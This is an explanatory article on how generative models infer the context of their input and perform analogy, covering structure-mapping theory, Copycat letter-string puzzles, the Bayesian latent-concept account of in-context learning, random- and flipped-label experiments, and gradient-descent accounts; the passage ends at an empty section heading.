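# Context inference and analogy in generative models trained on mixed internet data

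## Context inference, analogy and the claim that connects them

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or video after training on a large collection of existing material. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models of text, called language models. Researchers credit generative models with two seemingly related abilities, context inference and analogy. Context inference means working out what source, author, task or situation the input belongs to, and predicting accordingly. Analogy means applying a relation from one case to another that looks different. Researchers disagree about how far either ability extends beyond the training data.

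### Predicting a mixed collection

Language models learn by next-token prediction. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token slightly more probable. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) explains that nobody has to label the data by hand, because the next token in the original source serves as the label. To write new text, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

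This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Image and video models go through a different version of it, in which many learn to remove noise that the training procedure has added to a picture or clip.

The collection is a jumble of text and video. The text includes encyclopedia pages, forum threads, source code, novels, fan fiction, and exam papers with or without the answers. The videos include lectures, football matches, cartoons, dashcam footage and many clips of cats. Often a piece isn't labeled with its origin.

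Suppose a model has just read "Water boils at 100 degrees." In a physics textbook, the next sentence is probably about air pressure. In a joke, it might be "And a right angle boils at 90." On a cooking forum, someone might reply that they live at 2,500 metres and their pasta takes too long to cook. A model that always continued the sentence the same way would predict badly in at least two of these three contexts. The clues that distinguish them are elsewhere in the input, such as in a chapter heading, a username or an earlier joke.

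Reynolds and McDonell drew a practical lesson from this for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its probabilities reflect how any person might continue a text, rather than how one particular person would, so an ambiguous input can produce continuations that contradict each other, as if different people had written them. In their example, a user asks the model to be thorough and to point out the user's mistakes, and the model may produce a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong. They argue that framing the same conversation as one between a teacher and a student is more reliable, because that situation already implies the behaviour the user wants.

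In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) formalise the set-up. Each training sequence starts with a hidden task θ, drawn from a distribution π(θ). Each next item x<sub>t+1</sub> is then drawn from p(x<sub>t+1</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>, θ). The model is given the items but not θ, so it can predict well only by using the earlier items as clues to θ. The Bayesian account of these models treats this as literal inference, with π as a prior that the input updates. In Azizian and Hasan's own examples, θ is something simple, such as the coefficients of a straight-line relationship. Using θ to stand for "a sarcastic forum regular" applies the same idea much more loosely.

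In-context learning is when a model does a task better because of examples or other information in its input, with no change to its weights. A few-shot test puts a few solved examples before the question, while a zero-shot test gives the model only a description or a question. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, extend the term to any case where earlier context improves later predictions. This includes working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. On this view, few-shot prompting is one narrow case of using context, which ordinary language requires all the time.

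### Analogy as shared relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia article *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds on both sides, whether or not the things related look alike. The definition comes from her structure-mapping theory, which Gentner (1983) set out in *Structure-Mapping*. The theory distinguishes attributes from relations by their form. An attribute describes one object, as in LARGE(x). A relation connects two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation connects other relations, as when one collision causes another.

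Her main example compares an atom to the solar system. The solar system is the source, or familiar case (Gentner calls it the "base"), and the atom is the target. A person who understands the comparison pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. They then drop attributes, such as the sun's yellow color, and carry over relations. Since planets revolve around the sun, the person infers that electrons revolve around the nucleus.

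Some relations drop out too, though. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter than a planet. Only the first carries over. Gentner explains the difference by what she calls the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. In the solar system the connections are those of mechanics,

F = G·m<sub>sun</sub>·m<sub>planet</sub> / R² = m<sub>sun</sub>·a<sub>sun</sub> = m<sub>planet</sub>·a<sub>planet</sub>

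where F is the force between the two bodies, G the gravitational constant, R their distance, and m and a their masses and accelerations. The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more and does the revolving. Put electric attraction in place of gravity and the same pattern holds for the atom. Temperature appears nowhere in it. (People need not know the equations, Gentner adds. A vague sense that force, mass and motion hang together is enough.)

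The theory also distinguishes analogy from literal similarity and mere appearance. Another star with planets is literally similar to the solar system because the two share both relations and attributes. A sunflower that looks like the sun is a mere appearance match because the two share only attributes. Gentner places analogy and literal similarity on a continuum. The distinction matters for test design because, if a question shares both relations and attributes with its source, a correct answer does not show which resemblance the solver used.

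People are not especially good at the whole process either. Gentner's 2025 article divides it into retrieving a source from memory, mapping it onto the target and evaluating the result, and retrieval is the weak step. In an experiment by Trench and Minervino that she describes, participants had to make a persuasive case about a scenario that matched the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film, compared with 30% when only the relations matched.

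### Letter strings and Copycat

The Structure-Mapping Engine, a computer program that implements structure-mapping, takes two descriptions written in logic and searches for the best match between them. Mitchell (2021) objects in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* that whoever wrote the descriptions has already done much of the work of making the analogy. For example, someone might describe the Golden Gate Bridge as a relation among three things (the bridge, San Francisco and Marin County), but describe Joe Biden calling himself a bridge to a future generation of leaders as a relation between two. The engine would then fail to pair them, though people see the connection at once. Mitchell argues that people build and rebuild their descriptions while they map. Gentner's camp has published replies, and later versions of the engine can revise descriptions to a limited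 degree.

Letter-string puzzles make this rebuilding visible. Douglas Hofstadter invented them as a miniature world for studying analogy, and *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) describes a program that solves them. In the standard opening puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change ijk in the same way. Almost everyone answers ijl, because they see the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor in the alphabet". But other rules fit the example perfectly too. "Replace the last letter by d" gives ijd, "replace every c by d" leaves ijk alone because it has no c, and "replace any string by abd" gives abd.

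When the target is iijjkk, the old rule, "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", gives iijjkl. Mitchell (2001) reports in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* that most people instead answer iijjll. They treat the string as three pairs rather than six letters, and match the last pair to the c in abc. Their rule is "replace the rightmost *group* of letters by its successor". Hofstadter and Mitchell use the term "conceptual slippage" for this change, in which the new case prompts people to replace the concept "letter" with the related concept "group of letters". To reach iijjll, people have to describe the relation again to suit the target.

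Other targets require other slippages. For kji, most people answer lji, because the letters run alphabetically from right to left and so the leftmost letter plays the role of the last one. For xyz, z has no successor, since the alphabet does not wrap around here. Some people answer wyz. They see that abc is at the start of the alphabet and xyz is at the end, so they swap last for first and successor for predecessor, which moves the leftmost letter back by one.

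Copycat reaches its answers without a central plan. A network called the Slipnet holds about 60 built-in concepts, such as "successor", "rightmost", "group" and "opposite", and the distance between neighbouring concepts can change. Small pieces of code called codelets scan the strings and propose structures, for example that two letters are the same, that a run is in alphabetical order, or that a letter corresponds to a group. Each structure they build makes related concepts more active, which triggers more codelets to look for the same thing elsewhere. A quantity called temperature measures how little order the program has found. Choices are nearly random when the temperature is high, and become less random as structure accumulates and the temperature falls.

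Mitchell's results for the target mrrjjj show the benefit of this. In 1,000 runs, the program gave the obvious answer, mrrkkk, 705 times. In 42 runs it used the lengths of the groups, which are 1, 2 and 3, and answered mrrjjjj, which changes the lengths to 1, 2 and 4. The average final temperature, the program's own measure of answer quality, was 21 for the rare answer and 43 for the common one, where lower is better.

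Hofstadter and Mitchell meant "successor" to stand in for any real-world relation, such as "parent of" or "employed by". Whether skill with letters predicts skill with family or workplace relations is an empirical question. The puzzles' correct answers also depend on a preference that most people share, so a model that answers ijd has found a valid rule but not the one people prefer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) makes this point about the letter-string tests that Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave to GPT-3, in which the researchers' intuitions determined which answers counted as abstract reasoning.

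### A few-shot prompt as an analogy

Few-shot prompts call on both context inference and analogy. Lampinen and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye" and a blank. The model has to find the relation within each solved pair and apply it to the new word. They compare this to the classic analogy "Paris is to France as London is to what?", where the solver finds the relation in the first pair and assumes that it also holds in the second. In the few-shot prompt, the solved examples are the source and the query is the target. If that is right, a model that pretraining has made good at few-shot prompts may be good at analogies for the same reason, and vice versa.

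This describes the format well but leaves much open about ability. The examples in a prompt usually look much like the query (all are English phrases, say), so most few-shot tests fall near the literal-similarity end of Gentner's continuum. Some prompts contain no meaningful relation, such as those Lampinen and colleagues mention with arbitrary labels, where dogs are 1 and cats are 2. The prompt also includes the source of the analogy, so the test skips the retrieval step, which people find hardest.

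There is also evidence that training a model to predict does not always teach it analogy. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial tasks that required matching the entities of one category to those of another. Whether the ability appeared depended heavily on the data, training settings and model size.

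### Three readings of a correct answer

A model that answers ijl might have got there in several ways. The most deflationary explanation is approximate retrieval, in which the model adapts similar material from its training data without working out the relation. This is a reasonable concern because the abc puzzle has been in print for decades, and Gentner's 2025 article treats it as a key question in the dispute over GPT-3's analogy scores. If a model relies on retrieval, it should be more accurate on common material and less accurate when a tester changes the surface of a puzzle but keeps the relation. Given a shuffled alphabet, it should tend to produce the answer for the ordinary one. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which models did better on terms that were frequent in pretraining. Frequency effects alone are weaker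 evidence of retrieval, because more practice would also help a model that had learned the general skill.

Task selection is a more generous reading, in which the model can already do the task because pretraining taught it, and the examples in the input only indicate which task to do. Reynolds and McDonell argued for this view of GPT-3 using French-to-English translation, since a handful of examples cannot teach anyone French. They scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On the larger of their two models, a bare prompt with the names of the languages and no examples scored 33.3, against 27.9 for ten examples in OpenAI's format. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model inferred the wrong context and treated the example as part of a continuing story. But examples did sometimes help. The smaller model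 did slightly better with OpenAI's ten examples (25.1 against 23.5), and OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 examples for a model of about the larger size. The experiment also covered only one language pair.

Pan and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the language models GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. They used 16 classification datasets, such as film reviews to be marked positive or negative, under three conditions. The first used the correct labels. The second assigned the same label words to the examples at random, so a model could recognise the kind of task but learn nothing from the pairings. The third replaced each label with an arbitrary number, letter or symbol, so a model could learn the task only from the pairings.

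With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 percentage points when given just eight examples, and using larger models or more examples didn't improve the results much, as task selection predicts. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly, while large ones kept improving as examples were added. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their scores with correct labels, so they had learned something from the input. It is less clear how much they learned, because they already knew the concepts "positive" and "negative", even if the labels for them were new. Pan and colleagues concede that the models may have matched the pattern to a concept from pretraining.

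The strongest reading is relational transfer, in which the model applies a relation in a form that is new to it. This reading predicts that accuracy will hold when the surface form changes, even to material that the training data are unlikely to contain. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) tests this by giving the same simple letter-string puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. If a solver relies on familiar strings instead of the relation "next in the list", its accuracy should fall as the alphabet becomes less familiar.

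It is unclear how unfamiliar a task must be to count as new. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) starts from the premise that in-context learning cannot work on tasks wholly unrelated to those in pretraining. Novelty is therefore a matter of degree. Requiring a new relation would also be unfair, because Copycat has "successor" and "group" built in and only their combination is new. However, Azizian and Hasan find that selecting a known task and coping with unseen ones can respond differently to the same training data. In their analysis, training data with many rare, extreme tasks make selection more robust when test conditions shift, but hurt generalisation when data are limited.

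Even then, accuracy on new questions may not settle the matter. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four open language models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule, such as a condition that holds when one attribute is high and another is low. They checked that only one rule fit the examples. The models often labelled new cases correctly but stated the wrong rule, typically by including attributes that made no difference. A roughly correct rule gives the right answer to most questions, so testers need cases where it and the true rule give different answers. Stating the wrong rule does not prove that a model used the wrong rule, though, since a solver can follow a rule it cannot put into words, as most speakers do with the grammar of their own language.

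## The theory that predicting mixed documents requires inferring their context

GPT-3 could learn from a few solved examples, although nobody had trained it to do so and few-shot prompts look little like ordinary text. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that this ability is a by-product of predicting mixed documents. On their account, the model uses the examples to infer which kind of document it is predicting, from among the kinds it learned in training, just as it would use the opening paragraphs of any other text.

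### One latent concept per document

The theory has the same set-up as Azizian and Hasan's later paper, in which each sequence depends on a hidden θ. Here θ is a latent concept, such as a document's topic, format or author, and the prior p(θ) gives how common each concept is in the collection. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation.

A reader who knew θ could simply use that concept's probabilities. The model has only the text, so its best prediction is an average over all the concepts, with more weight on those that fit the text so far:

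p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt) dθ

The left side is the probability of a particular continuation. On the right, p(output | θ, prompt) is the probability that this continuation would have if θ were the true concept. The weight p(θ | prompt) is the posterior, the probability of θ after the model has processed the prompt. The integral adds up the products over all concepts (for a finite list, it is an ordinary sum). The posterior itself comes from Bayes' rule,

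p(θ | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | θ) · p(θ)

which multiplies how probable the concept makes the prompt by how common the concept was to begin with. The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

Next-token training rewards accurate probabilities, so a model that fitted the collection perfectly would have to output this average, whatever calculations it used. The theory therefore describes what an ideal predictor outputs, and does not require the network to contain a list of concepts or perform a step of Bayesian arithmetic.

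Suppose that 1% of documents have a "name, then nationality" format and the other 99% share a single alternative. Each example in the prompt, such as "Albert Einstein was German", is four times as likely under the format as under the alternative. The odds that the prompt has this format start at 1 to 99, and each example multiplies them by four. Suppose also that the correct nationality for the next name has a probability of 90% under the format and 10% under the alternative.

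| Examples in the prompt | Odds for the format | Posterior of the format | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 4 : 99 | 4% | 13% |
| 2 | 16 : 99 | 14% | 21% |
| 3 | 64 : 99 | 39% | 41% |
| 4 | 256 : 99 | 72% | 68% |
| 5 | 1,024 : 99 | 91% | 83% |

The first two examples barely help, and then the answer improves quickly, although every example provides the same amount of evidence. Rare formats also take few examples to identify. A format with a prior probability of one in a million would need only ten such examples to reach roughly even odds. This gives Reynolds and McDonell's task-selection view a mathematical basis.

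### Why prompts are odd documents

The example above doesn't show that a few-shot prompt is an improbable document under every concept, including the right one, because it joins unrelated examples. Xie and colleagues give the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", which the model should continue with "Polish". In a real biography, "German" might be followed by "physicist", but almost never by "Mahatma Gandhi". The text within each example helps to identify the concept, while the transitions between examples add noise that could favor any concept.

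To prove that the inference can still work despite this, Xie and colleagues assumed that each concept is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and produces a token in each. The next state depends only on the current one, and the concept sets the probabilities of the moves. Each prompt example starts from a fresh state and then follows the ordinary moves of the prompt's concept, θ\*, so only the joins between examples are unusual. A separator such as a line break marks each join. The proof assumes that no concept makes the separator vastly more likely than another does, and that θ\* never makes a join impossible. These assumptions limit how much each join can distort the comparison between concepts.

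The resulting condition is called distinguishability. It holds if, for every other concept θ,

Σ<sub>j=1…k</sub> KL<sub>j</sub>(θ\* ‖ θ) > ε<sub>start</sub> + ε<sub>delim</sub>

Here k is the number of tokens in an example. KL<sub>j</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at the j-th token, which measures how much better the right concept predicts that token than θ does, on average and on a logarithmic scale. The two ε terms are upper limits on how much the start of an example and the separator can favour θ. The tokens within an example must therefore favour the right concept by more than the start and separator together can favour a wrong one.

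When the condition holds, the weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one behaves like exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r approaches a negative number as n grows. This relative weight therefore shrinks exponentially, and with enough examples the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one.

In the worked example, suppose that each join makes the alternative look twice as likely. Each example then multiplies the odds by two instead of four, so five examples bring the posterior to 24% instead of 91%, and reaching 91% takes ten. If each join favoured the alternative by a factor of four, it would cancel the evidence from each example, and adding more examples would not help. Longer examples would still help, because they add terms to the left side of the condition without changing the right side. Xie and colleagues also cover concepts too similar to satisfy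 the condition. Such concepts make similar predictions anyway, and under some further assumptions the extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

### A test in an artificial language

Nobody can list all the concepts in internet text, so Xie and colleagues built a small artificial collection, GINC, in which they knew every concept. Five equally common hidden Markov models generated its 1,000 documents, which contain about 10 million tokens. The researchers trained LSTMs (an older type of network that reads one token at a time) and small transformers on GINC, then tested both on prompts with up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long.

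Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. In the version with 50 different tokens, given 64 of the longest examples, a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 16-layer one 85% and an LSTM 96%. The LSTM's success suggests that the structure of the data matters more here than anything peculiar to transformers. Xie and colleagues also report that larger transformers learned better in context even when they predicted the training language equally well, a result the theory can't explain. The evidence for this is thin, because the 12-layer model scored 81% against the 16-layer model's 85%, with overlapping error ranges, and both scored 98% in the version with 150 tokens.

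The most informative experiments remove the latent concept structure. When every training document came from the same concept, the model had nothing to infer during pretraining, and extra examples in the prompt then did not improve its accuracy. In another version, random transitions exposed the model to every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but gave documents no lasting concept, and in-context learning failed again. In-context learning therefore required documents that were consistent within themselves and different from one another, not just variety in the data.

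Models trained on GINC also showed two weaknesses seen in GPT-3. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a version of the language with more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unusual structure initially interferes with the model's predictions. Reynolds and McDonell had similarly found that adding one example to a bare translation prompt lowered GPT-3's score.

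### Known concepts and new ones

Xie and colleagues then gave a 4-layer transformer prompts from five concepts that were not in its training data, and it failed. This is expected under the theory, whose well-specification assumption requires the prompt's concept to be among those covered in pretraining. Bayesian updating cannot raise the probability of a concept whose prior is zero, however many examples the prompt contains.

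By itself, the theory explains task selection but not relational transfer. It can account for a model that recognises a letter-string puzzle and applies a familiar rule, but it gives no reason to expect a correct answer when the rule is new. The GINC failure is not strong evidence that real models have the same limit, because the GINC model was small and had only five concepts to learn from. Training experiments that vary the number of tasks test for this limit more directly.

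A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab suggests that the theory might be extended by treating a concept as a combination of several latent variables, such as subject matter and format. A model that had learned ten subjects and ten formats could then recognise all 100 combinations, even if its training data contained only 30 of them. The post discusses a test in which GPT-3 learned, almost perfectly, to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. Ordinary documents don't do this, but the model may have learned the general operations of swapping and permuting labels from other text.

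This would be much closer to analogy, and it resembles Copycat, which reaches new answers by combining built-in concepts. But the theorem does not show that models split concepts into reusable parts. The theory also risks explaining too much, because any success can be called "selection" if people may add a new combination to the list of concepts after seeing a model succeed.

### Random and flipped labels

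Experiments that change the labels in a few-shot prompt, like Pan and colleagues', also test the Bayesian account on real language models. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six models 16 examples per prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. The models ranged from 774 million to 175 billion parameters (weights) and were tested on 26 datasets, except for the two largest, which were tested on only six. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes lowered them more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated news sentences usually lowered scores by a further 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly.

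The Stanford post argues that these results make sense if the prompt is a set of clues to the task. Random labels remove one clue but leave the subject matter, the set of labels and the format in place. The results would be strange if the model were learning the task from the pairs, as a conventional learning program would.

A good Bayesian reader, however, should also become less confident as it sees more nonsensical labels, since the document's labels might be random. Accuracy can hide this change, because the top answer may stay the same while its probability drops. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore examined the probabilities, using as many examples as would fit in the input. For the largest model they tested, LLaMA-2 70B, random labels made the probabilities worse on all nine tasks. In a film-review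 task, the Falcon models also became less certain when the labels were random. These results fit the Bayesian account better than Min and colleagues' stronger claim that models do not learn new tasks from the prompt.

Kossen and colleagues also devised a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who wrote each one, given labelled examples. All the LLaMA-2 models beat chance. Training had surely exposed them to authorship puzzles and to many differences in writing style, but they could only have learned which style went with which name from the prompt. If this counts as selecting a known concept, the set of concepts must cover a continuous range of writing styles, making it far richer than GINC's set of five.

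Flipped labels are a harder test because they contradict what the model has already learned. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) labelled positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", and did the same for other two-way tasks. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the examples should score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, where perfect flipping would have given about 10%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance. Larger models overrode their prior knowledge of what "positive" means more readily, even though that knowledge is presumably firmer. One possible explanation is that they got more evidence from each example.

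The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, but versions with instruction tuning (extra training on tasks phrased as instructions) never dropped clearly below chance. The same tuning made the models better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". It seems to have strengthened their ability to learn from examples, but to have strengthened their reliance on the ordinary meanings of words even more.

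*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) treats adaptation to flipped labels as consistent with Bayesian updating. Kossen and colleagues' results fit this account less neatly. Their models partly learned flipped labels but remained less certain than with normal labels, and the gap stopped closing as examples accumulated. A Bayesian learner whose prior gives flipping some chance should eventually close that gap if the evidence is consistent. However, a prior over label meanings would explain why the models learned meaningless labels such as A and B more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones, and why they learned either assignment of A and B equally easily.

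In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, a newer study of eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, Krishna Kumar (2025) argues that few-shot prompts cannot override the meanings of labels at this size. The data don't support such a sweeping conclusion. It rests on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the measure counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label, which no answer can do. The accuracy figures are more useful. On average across eight tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with eight normal examples and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. On film and other sentiment reviews, the loss grew from 5–10 points with one flipped example to over 40 points with eight, when about half the answers followed the flipped labels. The experiment stopped at eight examples, while Wei and colleagues had used 32 in their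 two-way tasks, so it may have ended before the model fully switched to the flipped labels.

### Testing whether real models are Bayesian

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data is irrelevant. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. Tosses of a coin are exchangeable, as are patients in a drug trial. The property is

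p(Z<sub>n+1</sub> = z | Z<sub>1</sub>, …, Z<sub>n</sub>) = p(Z<sub>n+k</sub> = z | Z<sub>1</sub>, …, Z<sub>n</sub>)

where Z<sub>1</sub> to Z<sub>n</sub> are the observations so far. In words, the prediction for the next item must equal the prediction for an item k places ahead. This is the martingale property, named after processes whose expected future value is their present value.

If a coin has landed heads 35 times in 50 tosses, a Bayesian who initially considered every bias equally likely gives heads a probability of 36/52, or about 69%, on toss 51. The probability for toss 150 must also be 69% if no more tosses have been observed. A language model reaches toss 150 by generating the tosses in between. Some runs will have more heads and others more tails, but the average probability of heads over many runs should stay at 69%. If it drifts, the model is treating the tosses it generated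 as new evidence, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucination".

Falck and colleagues tested models from LLaMA-2 7B to GPT-4 on coin tosses, bell-curve numbers and invented patient records in plain English. Given 50 real tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 tosses. With the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records. In LLaMA-2 7B and GPT-3.5, uncertainty also shrank too slowly as the data grew. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

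A small chance of deviating at each step may explain some of the failures on long runs. Falck and colleagues point out that if this chance is p, a model's chance of deviating somewhere in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>. If p is 1%, that is 22% for 25 steps and 63% for 100. They allowed for this effect by concentrating on short runs and removing outliers, so it can't explain all the failures.

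A model of documents may not need to pass at all, because the property applies to a learner that treats the items as exchangeable, and items in internet text often aren't. A list of coin tosses might come from a statistics exercise, a faked dataset or a novel, and later items often differ from earlier ones because the document has moved on. Even a perfect predictor of such text might therefore use the order of the items. Kossen and colleagues also found that when a prompt contained equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, models favoured whichever kind came last. This is a fault if the learner should weigh all data equally, but it is sensible if the subject may have changed.

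So the martingale test counts against the claim that these models treat examples as interchangeable data and update on them correctly. A hospital would need that claim to hold before using a model to fill in missing patients' data. The test is weaker evidence about whether the models infer what kind of document they are reading. That broader claim is harder to refute, because some imaginable mixture of documents could justify almost any quirk in a model's predictions.

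Tests with a known mixture avoid that problem. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes experiments from the same year in which Agarwal, Dalal and Misra trained small transformers on controlled tasks and compared their predictions with the exact posterior. The paper concludes that trained models can approximate Bayesian prediction in such tasks, but that Xie and colleagues' theorem does not establish this for arbitrary prompts in natural language.

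### Gradient descent as a rival account

Another theory is that the model trains a small model of its own while it reads. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can imitate this process without changing its own weights.

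Their construction uses linear regression, where the task is to find the W in y = Wx from example pairs (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>). For N examples, one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> (Wx<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>) x<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>

where η is the step size, Wx<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub> is the current error on example i, and T marks a transposed vector. Multiplying by a new input x gives the change in the prediction for x. Each example then contributes its error times x<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>x, a measure of how similar the example is to the new input. Attention, the part of a transformer that carries information between tokens, does much the same thing. It compares the current token with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier tokens in proportion to the match.

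In a simple case, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, W starts at 0, and η is set to 0.4 for convenience. The gradient step gives W = (0.4/2) × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the prediction is 2×3 = 6. Attention can get the same prediction without computing W. It multiplies each example's input by the new input, giving 1×3 and 2×3, and uses these products to weight the answers 2 and 4. The result is 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6.

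The equivalence is exact for one layer of linear attention, a simplified form without the usual softmax step. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on random regression problems, it learned the same solution and matched gradient descent even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent by also correcting for the curvature of the error. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, which relies on curvature to take better steps, rather than gradient descent.

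These results may not extend to GPT-3. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that the regression models trained on exactly the kind of task they later faced, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The construction would also need more than 99.99% of the entries in some of LLaMA's weight matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples. They regard the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis.

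Later work has moved the gradient account closer to real transformers. *Learning without training* (2025) treats the effect of the context as an implicit change to the network's weights, and proves that in a simplified setting this change equals one step of gradient descent. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the idea of an implicit weight change to every token position, to later layers and to a standard component called layer normalisation. Its experiments still use linear regression. Saying that context implicitly changes the weights is also a weaker claim than saying that it acts as gradient descent, because almost any effect of context could be described as a weight change.

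The two accounts may be compatible. For a linear relationship with bell-curve noise and a bell-curve prior on W, the Bayesian average prediction is the solution to a standard problem called ridge regression, which gradient descent can solve. The Bayesian account would then describe what the model computes, and the gradient account would describe how it does so. *Filtering Beats Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly models in-context learning as a Bayesian estimate that the model revises with each token, with gradient descent as the special case without noise. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, prove that, under squared error and with fixed features, several ways of adapting to context reduce to a form of ridge regression. These proofs all depend on mathematical simplifications, so they show that the accounts are compatible but not that either is true of a large language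 model.

### From examples to roles and instructions

Nearly all of this work concerns prompts with labelled examples, which are a small part of what people type into a chatbot. Lampinen and colleagues use the term "in-context learning" more broadly. They base this on a comparison of two ideal predictors, one given the whole sequence so far and one given only the current item and its position. If the first predicts better, earlier items carry useful information, and training on such sequences should produce some kind of in-context learning.

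Even very simple tasks can require a model to use context. A network trained to repeat a pattern after a delay can learn to store patterns that never appeared in training. Grammatical agreement also depends on context. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", the verb "feed" has to agree with "boys" and not with the nearer "Fred", and simple networks could already handle this in 1991. In more complex cases, models continue a series of numbers with both a trend and a seasonal cycle, or learn the later tasks in a prompt faster because of the earlier ones. Some models improve even when the prompt contains only problems, without solutions. The latent-concept theory readily explains this, because a model can still identify the kind of document from a page of unsolved algebra problems.

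Role play fits the same pattern. Reynolds and McDonell found that a prompt introducing a "masterful French translator" who was about to translate the phrase worked better than a simple few-shot prompt. Text that follows such an introduction is more likely to contain a good translation. An instruction is an even more direct clue. The Stanford post describes it as an explicit observation of the latent concept, which examples reveal only indirectly. In the worked example, a sentence such as "Give each person's nationality" could provide as much evidence as five examples if it were about 1,000 times more likely under the right format.

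Lampinen and colleagues use "in-context learning" so broadly that showing it exists proves little about how far it generalises. A program that only counts how often one word follows another also uses context, but it can do almost nothing new with that context. They suggest asking separately whether a model can learn something new, whether it can learn the same thing from examples, instructions or explanations, and whether it can apply what it has learned in another form. The last question comes closest to analogy. In one of their demonstrations, a language model learned a function from examples and then applied it to kinds of items that were not in the examples.

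## Training experiments on which data produce context inference

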